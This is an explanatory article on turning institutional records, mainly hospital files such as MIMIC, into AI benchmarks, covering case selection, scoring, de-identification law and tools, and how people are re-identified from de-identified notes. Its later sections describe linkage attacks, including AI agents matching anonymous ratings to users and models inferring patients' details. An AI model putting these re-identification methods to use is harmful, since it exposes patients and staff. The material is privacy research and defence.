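# Building AI benchmarks from institutional records without leakage or privacy harm

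## How an institution's files become a test for AI

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items, with reference answers and a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Some benchmarks take their questions from exams. Others draw on institutional records, which are documents and data entries that an organisation made in its ordinary work. Hospitals keep doctors' notes, laboratory results and the standard billing codes used to report diagnoses and procedures to insurers. Courts keep filings and decisions. Software projects have issue trackers, which list reported bugs and requested changes, and help desks have support tickets, which contain a customer's complaint and the staff's replies.

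An institution's files often record both a problem and its outcome. Software records can include a bug report and the code change that closed it, and hospital records can include a patient's first-day blood tests and whether the patient was discharged or died. To make a test, an evaluator can hide the outcome and ask an AI system to supply it. Most of the published evidence on how well this works comes from medicine.

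### Why builders turn to records

Exams are becoming less useful for comparing medical AI systems. MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, was long a standard test. In September 2026, OpenEvidence's model Darwin became the first to score 100% on it (Bruce, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, 2026), so MedQA cannot show that a later model is better than Darwin.

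Exams also leave out much of the job. An exam question gives the relevant facts in clean prose, while a clinician has to find them in a file full of shorthand and contradictory entries. No licensing exam covers writing to an insurer to get a treatment approved, or choosing billing codes. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) makes this case and cites a review of language model evaluations in health care, which found that only 5% used real electronic health records (EHRs, the digital patient files) and 64% concentrated on licensing exams and diagnosis.

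Institutional records are hard to turn into a test because nobody wrote them as an answer key. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) explain in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* that hospital archives are designed for storage, and that researchers often cannot access them or struggle to understand their structure.

### MIMIC, the database most studies use

That paper describes the main exception, MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a de-identified hospital database that researchers anywhere can apply to use. According to Stanford HAI's *Advancing Responsible Healthcare AI with Longitudinal EHR Datasets* (2025), the vast majority of reported results are based on either MIMIC or private data that outsiders cannot check. PhysioNet, the platform that hosts MIMIC and many other datasets, has by its own account (2026) helped support tens of thousands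 of research papers.

All of MIMIC comes from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The current version, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), covers 364,627 people who came to the hospital's emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2022. It includes 546,028 hospitalizations and 94,458 intensive care stays. The tables hold laboratory results, prescriptions, doctors' orders, billing codes, transfers between wards and bedside measurements, and researchers can link them to separate collections of free-text notes and chest X-rays. The team deliberately did not clean the data, so implausible values remain, as they would in a working hospital.

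MIMIC is a database, and each research group that makes a benchmark from it has to supply the question and the scoring rule. Two papers that report "mortality prediction on MIMIC" may therefore use different tasks and different patients.

### From files to test items

In this invented example, a hospital has records of 10,000 admissions of 6,000 patients from 2021 to 2025, and 300 of those admissions ended in death. The task is to predict, 24 hours after admission, whether the patient will die in hospital.

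The builder first selects cases. A patient who died or went home in the sixth hour cannot get a prediction at hour 24, so the 10,000 admissions all lasted at least a day. Every such rule changes what the test measures. MIMIC's own selection rule, for instance, excludes patients treated only in outpatient clinics.

Next the builder sets the exact question and the prediction time, which is when the system must answer. Nothing recorded after that moment may serve as input. "Will this patient die?" is too vague to score, so for the example hospital the builder changes it to "Will this patient die before discharge from this stay?" A patient who dies at home a week after discharge then counts as a survivor. A later prediction time can make a test much easier, as when a system tested on court files answers after the hearing instead of on the day of filing.

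The builder then deletes everything that staff could not yet have seen at hour 24. The remaining input might be the admission note, the first blood tests, and a day of heart rates and blood pressures. The builder turns these into text for a language model, or into a row of numbers for an older statistical model.

The reference answer, or label, can come directly from the record or from a person who writes it for the test. In this example, it comes from the hospital's discharge table, which records whether each patient died or left alive. Death is about as reliable as a hospital label can be, whereas a diagnosis code or a judge's ruling is a person's decision and may be wrong.

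De-identification means removing or replacing details that name or point to a person. The MIMIC team removed the identifiers listed in HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and replaced patient numbers with random ones. The team also ran a de-identification algorithm over free text where needed and shifted all of a patient's dates by the same random amount.

The builders next split the records into a training set, which a model may learn from, and a test set, which it must not see until scoring. A model that has seen the test answers can repeat them without having learned anything that carries over to new patients. Many builders also set aside a validation set for choosing between versions of a model. The example hospital might put 8,000 admissions into training and 2,000 into the test. Researchers using MIMIC typically draw their own split, which, according to Stanford HAI, means that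 comparing two large models fairly can require retraining both from scratch. Stanford's own record datasets therefore come with one fixed split for everyone. The MIMIC team took a step toward this in 2022, when it removed 15,748 patients from the public release to keep as an internal test set.

After choosing a score, the builder has to decide who gets the items. Publishing them lets anyone check the work, while withholding them protects the patients and keeps the answers out of future training data but forces outsiders to trust whoever runs the test. Gated access is a compromise in which researchers apply for the data and sign an agreement on how they will use it.

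### Scoring a prediction

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is nearly useless for the example hospital because a program that predicts survival for every patient is right 97% of the time. Test builders usually have the model give each patient a risk score instead, then measure how well the scores rank patients who died above those who survived.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting as half. Suppose ten patients are ranked by risk score, highest first, and the two who died rank first and fourth. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor gives 2 × 8 = 16 pairs. The first patient outranks all eight survivors and the fourth outranks six, so AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875.

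AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on how many false alarms come with each death found. A common way to compute it is to go down the ranked list of patients, calculate at each death the share of patients so far who died, and average those shares. If the only two deaths are in first and fourth place, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, which average 0.75.

If each survivor is replaced by ten survivors of almost the same risk, death becomes rarer but AUROC stays at 0.875, because 140 of 160 pairs are in the right order. The second death, however, is now in 22nd place behind 20 survivors, so its share falls to 2/22 and AUPRC drops to about 0.55. A doctor who wants to catch both deaths must look at 22 patients instead of four, a difference that only AUPRC reflects. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 anywhere, but its AUPRC is roughly the share of positives, which is about 0.03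 in the example hospital. An AUPRC of 0.30 would therefore be ten times chance there, but only slightly better than chance on a ward where a quarter of the patients die.

### Three benchmarks in use

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, is among the largest tests of language models on clinical text. It contains 87 tasks drawn from 59 existing datasets in nine languages. Sixty-eight of the tasks come from health records or clinical case reports, and 19 come from online consultations between patients and doctors. The tasks include triage, diagnosis, prognosis, extracting facts from notes, and billing codes. The team kept each dataset's original labels, some from expert annotators and some from structured entries in the records, and did not have clinicians re-check them. It tested 95 models, including DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, several Gemini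 versions, Llama 4 and Qwen3.

The widely repeated result was the gap between scores on medical exams and scores on BRIDGE. Mass General Brigham's *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care* says the best model scores as high as 92 on medical exams and only 44.8% on BRIDGE, but those figures come from two different models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 92 on the exams and 44.2 on BRIDGE, where Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 44.8 and GPT-4o also scored 44.2. That difference is small, and the percent sign is more misleading. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) misread it to mean that the strongest model handled fewer than half of the clinical tasks.

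The overall score averages accuracy on classification tasks, F1 on extraction tasks, and ROUGE on summaries and free-text answers. F1 combines the share of extracted items that are right with the share of right items found. ROUGE measures word overlap with a reference text, so a good summary loses points for using different words. DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.6 on judging whether one clinical statement follows from another and 9.9 on assigning standard medical codes, and both were the best results of any model. An average of these two scores doesn't describe performance on either task, and for the same reason the difference between 92 and 44 doesn't measure the gap between exams and practice.

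The coding result is the clearest sign that the models have real weaknesses, but some of the shortfall looks like unfamiliarity with what each dataset's makers wanted. When Wu and colleagues put five solved examples before each question, 91 of the 95 models improved. DeepSeek-R1 rose to 51.4, and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the lead with 55.5. The leading models here date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are better evidence about the test than about what AI can do now.

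MedHELM, which Bedi and colleagues built at Stanford, is a collection of 37 benchmarks, of which 16 are public, seven are gated and 14 are private. To get a score on the private ones, a developer submits a model, and the Stanford team runs it in its own secure environment and releases only the result. This also makes it possible to compare a model's scores on public items with its scores on items it cannot have seen before. Bedi and colleagues distinguish MedHELM from BRIDGE by writing that BRIDGE uses no real patient records, but the BRIDGE team's list of sources contradicts this.

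*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) is a different sort of test, in which the AI has to operate the record system. The researchers drew 100 patients at random from Stanford's de-identified archive, took five years of their laboratory results, vital signs, diagnoses and orders (785,207 entries), and gave them invented names, addresses and record numbers. They loaded these records onto a server that accepts the same kind of requests as commercial hospital software. Two physicians supplied 300 tasks, though *PhysicianBench* (2026), a later test of the same type, reports that they came from only 10 templates. In one task, the AI must look up a patient's latest potassium level and, if it is too low, order a replacement dose by a given rule. The instructions include the current date and time, so the prediction time is part of the item.

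For questions, the grader compares the system's reply with the output of a reference solution. For orders, it checks the content of the request against rules, and the order never changes the chart. The best model of early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded on 69.67% of the tasks. The setting comes from the records and the right answers come from the physicians and programmers, so what the hospital's doctors did for these patients doesn't affect the grading. This avoids treating a recorded decision as correct, but it results in tasks that are simpler than most decisions in a real chart.

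### Two demands

Anyone who builds such a benchmark has obligations to two groups of people. Those who rely on the score need it to measure the ability it is named for, so that a model with a high AUROC at the example hospital can identify, after one day, which patients are in danger. The people in the files, most of whom never heard of the test, must not be harmed by it. A benchmark can meet one of these obligations and fail the other. The hospital could publish a sound test that lets a neighbour recognise a patient, or it could disguise its patients well but include a note written after a death, which reveals the outcome. Sometimes the obligations conflict, because exact dates that help a checker see what staff knew at hour 24 also help a stranger identify the patient.

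## What de-identification removes and what it misses

Before anyone outside the example hospital may see a test item, the builder has to deal with the names, dates, phone numbers and record numbers in the files. People often confuse three terms for this. De-identification is the process of removing or replacing such details. Pseudonymisation replaces a person's identity with a code, such as "patient 4471", which keeps that person's records together and lets whoever holds the key recover the name. Anonymisation is an outcome, reached only when nobody can identify the people in the data by any realistic means.

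Benchmark builders usually want a code for each patient, because they need to know which admissions belong to the same person. A file with these codes can count as de-identified in the United States but only as pseudonymised in Europe, where the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to it in full.

### The American rule

HIPAA gives a hospital two ways to de-identify records. One, called Safe Harbor, requires it to remove 18 types of identifier, including names, phone numbers, email addresses, record numbers and full-face photographs. *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) describes the detailed rules. The hospital must reduce dates to the year and record every age above 89 as "90 or older". It may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code only if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The last type is any other unique identifying number, characteristic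 or code. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone, so a rural clinic with the only local case of a rare disease fails this test even after removing all 18 types.

The other route is expert determination, in which someone with recognised statistical expertise examines the data and documents that the risk of re-identification is very small. It costs more but preserves more detail, such as the exact dates that a test like the hour-24 prediction needs. Many builders shift the dates instead of deleting them.

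### The European test

The GDPR has no such list. Data are anonymous if they do not relate to an identified or identifiable person, and a person is identifiable if someone could pick them out by means "reasonably likely to be used". In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, issued draft guidelines on how to apply this test. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) propose three criteria: nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data about that person, or infer something new about them. Data that meet all three can safely be considered anonymous, while data that fail any of them need further analysis and may still be anonymous. The draft was open for comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

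Whether coded data counts as personal data can depend on who holds it. *EDPS v SRB*, which the EU Court of Justice decided in September 2025, concerned coded comments that the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, had passed to a consultancy. On the Court's reasoning, coded data need not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. The board still had to tell the people concerned who would receive their comments, because that duty arose when it collected the comments and knew who had written them.

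The guidelines apply the same reasoning to a hospital that sends coded excerpts to an independent research institute, where the data are personal if the institute itself can identify the people in them. When a contractor processes records on another organisation's behalf, the data are personal for the contractor too if that organisation can identify the people. An openly published benchmark would presumably have to prevent identification by anyone likely to download it. In an earlier case about a press release, the Court considered whether investigative journalists, who are better at research than the average reader, could identify the person described.

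Italy's regulator, the Garante, tested an anonymity claim by the health data company IQVIA against these ideas. It fined the company €7 million in a decision dated 23 September 2026 (EDPB, *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing*, 2026). *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026) describes the case in detail. IQVIA's database held records of one million patients of 800 family doctors, going back to 2001. An add-on in the doctors' software copied the records without the name field and gave each patient a code. IQVIA called the result anonymous and pointed to a low risk score based on k-anonymity, a measure of how many people share the same combination of chosen details, such as birth year and sex.

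The Garante rejected this argument because each patient's code never changed. The code linked all of a person's diagnoses, prescriptions and tests to their birth year, sex and location, which was enough to isolate a patient. A k-anonymity score covers only the columns chosen for it, and a long medical history can be unique even if thousands of people share the patient's age and sex. The *SRB* argument also failed, because IQVIA had chosen the add-on, paid the software company and owned the database, so it was more than a recipient. The plainest failure was that the add-on did not clean the free-text fields, where doctors had typed names, tax codes and addresses. This left direct identifiers for 3,370 patients in the database. IQVIA has reserved the right to appeal.

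In May 2026, France's data protection regulator, CNIL, fined an IQVIA subsidiary €5 million over two health data warehouses, one of them supplied by about 14,000 pharmacies (CNIL, *Health data*, 2026). CNIL also rejected the claim that the data were anonymous, according to GRC Report's *France's Privacy Regulator Calls IQVIA's Bluff With €5 Million Health Data Fine*. Like those warehouses, MIMIC gives each patient one lasting random number, so a European hospital that copied its design could not call its data anonymous just because the names were gone.

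### How the tools work

Tables are fairly easy to de-identify because identifiers such as names usually have their own columns. Free text is harder, and there are several kinds of tools for it. Rules match patterns, such as the digits and hyphens of a phone number, and dictionaries match listed names and places. Both are fast and predictable, but neither can reliably tell whether "May" is a month or a person's name. Trained taggers are small language models that learn from notes in which people have marked every identifier, and they use the surrounding words to classify each word. A large language model doesn't need marked notes, only a prompt that lists the identifier types and tells it to replace each identifier with a placeholder.

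*Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) reports speeds of about 2,000 words per second for a common BERT-type tagger and about 10 for a language model with 70 billion parameters, which also needed two graphics cards. For an archive of millions of notes, that difference in speed may determine which type of tool to use.

Many systems combine several kinds of detector. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, tested the layers separately and together on nursing notes containing 844 identifiers. Recall, the share of true identifiers that a tool finds, was 25.7% for patterns alone, 87.0% for a trained tagger, and 95.6% for a language model running on a local computer. Using the tagger and the language model together raised recall to 98.7%, but precision, the share of flagged items that really are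 identifiers, fell from the language model's 87.6% to 57.1%. When the language model reviewed its own findings, it discarded about a quarter of the true identifiers.

The replacement text a tool uses also affects how easily a reader can spot the identifiers it misses. If the tool replaces every name it catches with "[NAME]", any name it misses stands out. An approach known as "hiding in plain sight" instead replaces each name it catches with a realistic surrogate, meaning a plausible false name. If a note has 53 identifiers and the tool replaces 51 with surrogates, a reader sees 53 believable details and can't easily tell which two are real.

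In *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) replaced the identifiers in 1,381 Stanford notes with surrogates. They replaced names with other names of the same form, record numbers with numbers of the same length and structure, and phone numbers and places with random plausible ones. They shifted all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, between 3 and 90. Surrogates protect best against a stranger browsing the notes. Someone who searches for a particular rare surname and finds it has good reason to think it is real.

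### A hundred notes from Texas Children's Hospital

In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) tested eight large language models, two purpose-built tools and two simple baselines on 100 notes from 96 patients of the children's cancer service at Texas Children's Hospital in Houston. (PHI is protected health information, HIPAA's term for the information that must be removed.) Three trained annotators marked 5,322 identifiers in the notes, of which 72% were dates and 22% names. The prompt for the language models listed HIPAA's 18 types of identifiers.

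| System | Kind | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | large language model | 98.3% | 69.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | large language model | 96.9% | 61.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | large language model | 96.0% | 88.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | large language model | 93.1% | about 88% |
| OpenMed PII | trained tagger | 80.1% | 69.4% |
| spaCy with patterns | general tagger and rules | 77.3% | 34.4% |
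| Stanford TiDE | tagger and rules | 75.9% | about 80% |
| Patterns only | rules | 57.4% | 96.4% |

This table understates how well TiDE works. TiDE normally also looks up each patient's known name and numbers, but the team switched that off so that every system had the same input. Even without the lookup, TiDE had the highest recall of all the systems, at 97.6%, on 49 neurology notes from the same hospital, which contained mostly ordinary identifiers. The language models' big lead on the cancer notes came largely from items that only context reveals, such as pager codes and internal extensions.

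The language models also missed identifiers. Of the 211 that Sonnet 4.6 missed, 61 were local: 38 abbreviations of institutions, such as "TCH" for the hospital itself, 15 names of buildings or facilities, such as "Mark Wallace Tower", and eight department or clinic codes. HIPAA's list doesn't name any of these. Palacios and colleagues argue that the list's catch-all category covers them, because a named specialist facility, a rare diagnosis and a date of treatment can together identify a child. The argument is stronger for buildings and clinics than for "TCH", at least in a benchmark that names its source hospital.

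When the researchers added staff names, pager numbers, institution names and building names to the prompt, Sonnet caught 48 of the 61. Its precision dropped from 88.1% to 80.7% because it also began removing clinical content. Adding examples of what to leave alone raised precision to 82.9%, with recall at 96.9%. The team wrote these instructions after studying errors on the same 100 notes, so the gain at another hospital could be smaller.

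The human annotations used as the reference turned out to be incomplete. The language models had removed 414 apparent identifiers that the annotators had not marked, and each had counted as a model error. An expert reviewed 49 of these and found that all were real identifiers. In the ten notes where models and annotators disagreed most, the team then marked every occurrence of the 22 terms involved, which added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. On those ten notes, Sonnet's recall with the basic prompt fell from 97.2% to 84.7%.

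The 84.7% figure is not an estimate for the whole collection, because the ten notes were deliberately chosen as the worst cases and nobody reviewed the other 365 items. The accuracy of a recall figure also depends on how complete the list of identifiers is, and trained annotators at the hospital had overlooked the names of their own operating rooms.

### From identifiers to whole notes

A tool with 96% recall can still leave at least one identifier in most notes. The Texas notes have about 53 identifiers each. If the tool catches each one with probability 0.96, and misses are independent, the chance that it catches all 53 is about 11% (0.96^53). For 95% of such notes to be fully clean, recall would have to be about 99.9%.

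The actual share of clean notes was higher than this calculation predicts. For DeepSeek V3.2, which had a recall of 98.3%, the prediction is about 40%, but the model cleaned about 60% of the notes. No model cleaned more than 65%. One reason the share was higher than predicted is that the number of identifiers varies between notes. If one note has five identifiers and another has 101, the average is 53. At 96% recall, the first note has an 82% chance of being clean and the second less than 2%, so the average chance is about 42%, even if misses are independent. The Texas notes ranged in length from 91 characters to more than 32,000.

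Misses also cluster in particular notes. A model that does not recognise "TCH" as a hospital will probably leave it in wherever it occurs, so one gap can produce ten misses in a single note and none in the next. For a given number of misses, this clustering raises the share of clean notes, but it also puts most of the risk on certain patients. In the Texas data, these were children whose notes contained many local names. All these shares count a note as clean if it contains nothing from the annotators' original list, so the true figures are lower.

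### New hospitals and unfamiliar names

De-identification tools often do worse on notes from a new source. Burkin cites an experiment in which a tagger trained on i2b2, a standard collection of annotated American hospital notes, found 39% of the names in PhysioNet's nursing notes, while dictionary tools found 97%. The gap may slightly overstate the advantage of dictionary tools, because deid, a well-known one, was developed on these notes. Still, a tagger that misses about three in five names is unfit for preparing notes for release, even if it scored well on i2b2.

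Posada and colleagues cite another study, in which a tagger's F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.86 at a new institution. In their own tests, a tagger trained on Stanford notes found 79% of hospital names in other Stanford notes but only 39% in i2b2. The share of patients' names it found fell less, from 88% to 79%. Part of the drop may be due to differences in how some categories are defined in the two collections. But it makes sense that the drop was largest for hospital names, since each region has its own hospitals.

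De-identification tools can also miss more identifiers for patients from some backgrounds. Zambare and colleagues trained taggers on MIMIC notes filled with invented American names, addresses and phone numbers, then tested them on identifiers from other language traditions. BERT's recall fell from 99% to 83% for French identifiers, 80% for Mandarin and 75% for Bengali. A hospital using such a tool would protect some groups of patients much less than others. The problem is easy to fix, though. After training on notes with identifiers from several traditions, BERT found at least 98% of identifiers in each of the five non-English traditions tested, even when the researchers had left that tradition out of its training.

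A builder therefore can't rely on a published recall figure and has to check a sample of the hospital's own notes by hand. The Texas result suggests that the person checking should have a list of local buildings, clinics and abbreviations.

### When redaction changes the right answer

A de-identification tool that removes too much harms the benchmark more than it harms privacy. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare et al., 2025) measured this damage on 2,000 MIMIC discharge summaries, with invented identifiers filled in, and 204 referral letters to rheumatologists in Alberta. For each of three tools on each collection, a computer scientist and a physician reviewed 500 words that the tool had wrongly changed or removed.

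On the MIMIC summaries, 89% of the errors made by the tool Deidentify altered clinically relevant information, compared with 53% for the tagger ClinicalBERT and 50% for the language model Llama 3.3. Physicians judged most of these losses severe, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment. The shares were much lower on the Alberta letters, from 3% to 18%, partly because many of the words removed there were details of doctors and clinics. These percentages don't measure how often errors occur. Llama wrongly removed about 25 words per MIMIC summary, so each summary lost about a dozen clinically relevant words.

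One loss the researchers list is the word "stop" in "stop smoking". Losing a word like this can reverse the answer to a test item. Suppose a note tells a patient to "stop warfarin five days before the operation" and the tool deletes "stop". The question is what the patient should do about warfarin, and the answer key, which the builder wrote from the original note, is "stop taking it". A system could reasonably read the remaining words as an instruction to take the drug, and it would be marked wrong.

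Even correct de-identification can change which treatment a record supports. SHIELD caps ages at 89, in line with HIPAA's treatment of the very old. Suppose a 97-year-old man weighs 50 kg and has a blood creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL. A common formula, (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine), estimates his kidney function at 29.9 millilitres per minute. With his age changed to 89, the estimate rises to 35.4. Many drugs need a lower dose below 30, so the original record supports a reduced dose and the released record supports a full one. Replacing real places with surrogates carries a similar risk, for instance when the country a feverish patient has just visited is the clue to malaria.

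Automatic checks catch only some of the harmful changes that redaction makes. Aghakasiri and colleagues built a check in which a language model compares each passage before and after redaction. On the notes they used to develop it, the check caught between 54% and 86% of the harmful changes that people had marked, depending on the tool and the collection. It is safer to have a clinician answer each item from the released text alone, and to repair or drop the item if the clinician's answer no longer matches the key.

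### Staff and relatives

A patient's file also identifies other people. Notes name the doctor who wrote them and the nurse to page. Children's notes mention parents and other carers, and a family history can disclose the illness of a sister who was never a patient at the hospital. HIPAA's list includes identifiers of a patient's relatives, employers and household members. HIPAA generally does not require a hospital to remove the names of treating staff, but the GDPR protects any identifiable person, including staff.

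Studies differ on whether doctors and clinics count as identifiers, which makes their scores hard to compare. Aghakasiri and colleagues told Llama 3.3 to ignore doctors and clinics, and it found 99% of the other identifiers in the Alberta letters. When they rescored 100 letters with doctors and clinics counted as identifiers, recall was 81% because the model had skipped them as instructed. The Texas annotators counted staff as identifiers from the start.

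Staff names in a benchmark deserve more care than the American rule requires. A test that compares an AI system's answers with what clinicians did also reveals those clinicians' decisions, and a colleague who recognises one of the clinicians can see which decisions the test treats as mistakes. Support tickets similarly expose the employees who answered them, and court files name witnesses who had no choice about appearing.

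## Recognising a person after the identifiers are gone

Suppose the example hospital removes every name, address and record number from its files. A test item might still describe a 71-year-old woman from a certain district who came in with a rare blood disease. A neighbour who had heard about her illness could recognise her, and so could a stranger with a list of local patients and their ages, districts and diagnoses.

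Her sex, age, district and disease are quasi-identifiers, details that narrow down who a person could be without naming them. If half of the hospital's 6,000 patients are women, 3,000 fit the first detail. If one in 50 of those is 71, 60 remain, and if one in ten of the 60 lives in the district, six remain. If one patient in 200 has the disease, the expected number who fit all four details is 0.03. This calculation assumes the details are independent, which they rarely are, but a patient who does fit all four is very probably the only one.

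### From a description to a name

Linkage means matching a record that has no name to another source through the details they share. In the classic demonstration, the privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney showed in 2000 that ZIP code, date of birth and sex together single out 87% of people in the United States. She also found the Massachusetts governor's medical records in a dataset without names by matching it to public records. *Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this work directly influenced HIPAA's Safe Harbor rule.

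A person's habits can be as distinctive as their demographics. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites a study in which four records of where and when a person was were enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset. It also describes how two researchers matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on a film website.

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated a version of the Netflix experiment with AI agents. Each agent received a few of one person's ratings, with stars and dates slightly altered, and had to find that person among 1,000 anonymous users. With only two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the original hand-built method and 53.3% for Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, all three succeeded at least 97% of the time.

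A hospital file is also a series of dated events. Date shifting changes the dates but keeps the gaps between them, so someone who knows that a colleague was in hospital twice, 17 days apart, can still look for a file with that gap.

Regulators often express the risk as a group size. If six patients fit a description, an attacker who picks one at random has a one in six chance of being right. Ontario's privacy commissioner has used a risk threshold of 0.09, or about one in 11, according to *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026). The US agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance for older people, similarly suppresses any table cell with fewer than 11 patients. *PrivMeSA* (2026), which tests medical AI agents on emergency department records, uses the Medicare rule and treats a visit as identifiable if ten or fewer visits match its details. Those details include vital signs, the patient's complaint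 and how the patient arrived, none of which is on HIPAA's list of identifiers.

Free text is harder to assess this way, because a note can contain details that nobody has put in a column. *DIRI* (Morris, Campion and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure the risk directly. The researchers trained a model to match notes on heart failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York to a database of several thousand patient profiles. The model still matched 9% of the notes to the right patient after the best of three de-identification tools had masked more than 20% of the text. Quasi-identifiers explained about half of the correct matches in heavily masked notes. For example, one patient was the only person in the database with their combination of age, sex and city.

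The 9% figure comes from conditions that favoured the attacker. The profiles included record numbers, birth dates and addresses, and the team chose notes whose opening lines contained many of those details. An early version of the system, which used the first note in each patient's file, was only 5% accurate.

### The argument that useful notes cannot be anonymous

Jiang and colleagues, who work at New York University (NYU), argue that better tools cannot solve this problem. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

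1. A clinical note is useful only if it keeps its medical content.
2. Medical content correlates with who the patient is.
3. Language models can learn that correlation and use it to work back towards the patient.
4. Therefore a useful note cannot be fully anonymous.

They draw this as a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. A patient's identity affects three kinds of content in the note: the details on HIPAA's list, the medical facts, and everything else, such as hobbies. De-identification removes only the first kind. In their invented example, the birth date and ZIP code are removed, but the note still includes the patient's pregnancy and love of dressage. A reader can infer that the patient is an adult woman who probably lives in an affluent area.

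To test the argument, the team collected 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a large hospital system, and de-identified them with a common tool called Philter. They then trained a small language model, BERT, to predict six facts about each note: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient's home area was richer or poorer than the median, and the year and month the note was written. No patient had notes in both the training data and the test data.

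The model predicted the borough with an AUROC of 58.6% from the diagnosis alone, 78.4% from the de-identified note, and 82.8% from the original note. Guessing would give 50%. The model recovered the patient's sex with more than 99.7% accuracy but predicted the month only slightly better than chance.

The researchers next simulated an attempt to find the patient by picking at random from everyone in a database who fitted the model's predictions. The chance of success is the probability that this group includes the right patient, divided by the size of the group. If a group of 60 has a 20% chance of including the patient, the chance of success is 0.20/60, or about 0.33%. The highest success rate the team found was 0.34%, or roughly one note in 300. That is about 37 times the highest rate, 0.0091%, for an attacker who always guessed the most common value of each attribute.

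### How far the premises hold

The first premise is true, but how much content a note must keep depends on the task. A test of whether an AI can replace a patient's potassium correctly needs blood results and a drug list, but not the mention of dressage. The NYU figures suggest that cutting content could help, because most of the information about the borough came from parts of the note other than the diagnosis, and a builder can cut some of those parts. Some of the signal may also have come from identifiers that Philter missed, such as the name of a clinic in Brooklyn, which would be a failure of the tool rather than evidence of a paradox.

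The second and third premises are hard to dispute. Diseases vary with age, sex and income, and even a small model learned the pattern from 1,000 training examples. But the correlation may not reveal much. Several of New York's boroughs have more than a million residents each, so correctly predicting a patient's borough is far from enough to identify the patient.

How well a model predicts a patient's borough from a note is a poor measure of how easily someone can find the patient. An original note can contain the patient's name, which identifies the patient almost at once, yet the AUROC for the borough was only 82.8% with the original notes and only 4.4 points lower with the de-identified ones. The small gap that Jiang and colleagues stress therefore doesn't support their conclusion that the vast majority of re-identification risk comes from content considered safe to share.

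The 0.34% figure is better evidence because it concerns individual people. But it depends on the attacker having a complete list of the hospital's patients, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a partial list would make the attack harder. Two of the six predicted facts are the year and month of the note, which are in the hospital's own records but not in a voter roll. The attacker also needs thousands of notes with known patient details to train the model. A hospital employee might have all this, but a stranger who downloads a benchmark normally wouldn't.

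The success rate also depends on the size of the list. The simulated attack covered about 17,000 patients. With ten times as many similar patients, each group would be ten times larger and the success rate would fall to about 0.03%. The team's estimate that a 0.34% risk would expose more than 800,000 urban Americans is therefore weak, because it applies a rate measured on one hospital's patients to 278 million people.

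The researchers call 0.34% a conservative lower bound because their attacker picks at random from the final group, whereas a real one could search social media for further clues. Picking at random does understate the risk, but the complete patient list overstates it, so the risk in a real release could be higher or lower than 0.34%. The figure is also an average, so a patient with a rare disease may be easy to find even if one with a common complaint faces almost no risk.

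The conclusion holds if "fully anonymous" means zero risk. Neither HIPAA nor the GDPR requires that, so a hospital still has to estimate the risk given its own notes and who is likely to read them.

### When almost no names are left

*The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues, 2026), a German study, seems to point the other way. It combined 13 detectors and replaced anything that at least one of them flagged as an identifier, except dates. The system was tested on 400 German cardiology letters, 1,268 court judgments, 5,994 news and other texts, and 58,636 Enron emails. It missed one of 2,800 mentions of people in the cardiology letters. In a blog post of the same title (Maier, 2026), the lead researcher writes that with enough detectors, pseudonymising clinical text "has become very safe".

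The team tried several attacks on the result. One matched false names to real ones by frequency, since the most common false name might stand for the most common real one. With a public list of names, it identified nobody. Another attack, context linkage, tried to recognise people by the words that usually surround their names in other documents. It ranked the right person first 72% of the time in the original emails. After replacement, it did so 0.9% of the time, or 3.9% if the attacker could train on labelled examples, compared with 0.03% by chance.

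Missed names increased context linkage considerably. When the researchers replaced only what two detectors agreed on, the share of personal names caught in the emails fell from 99% to 83%, and linkage rose to 5.1%. This is good evidence for using many detectors on text where the same people keep appearing, such as support tickets or office email.

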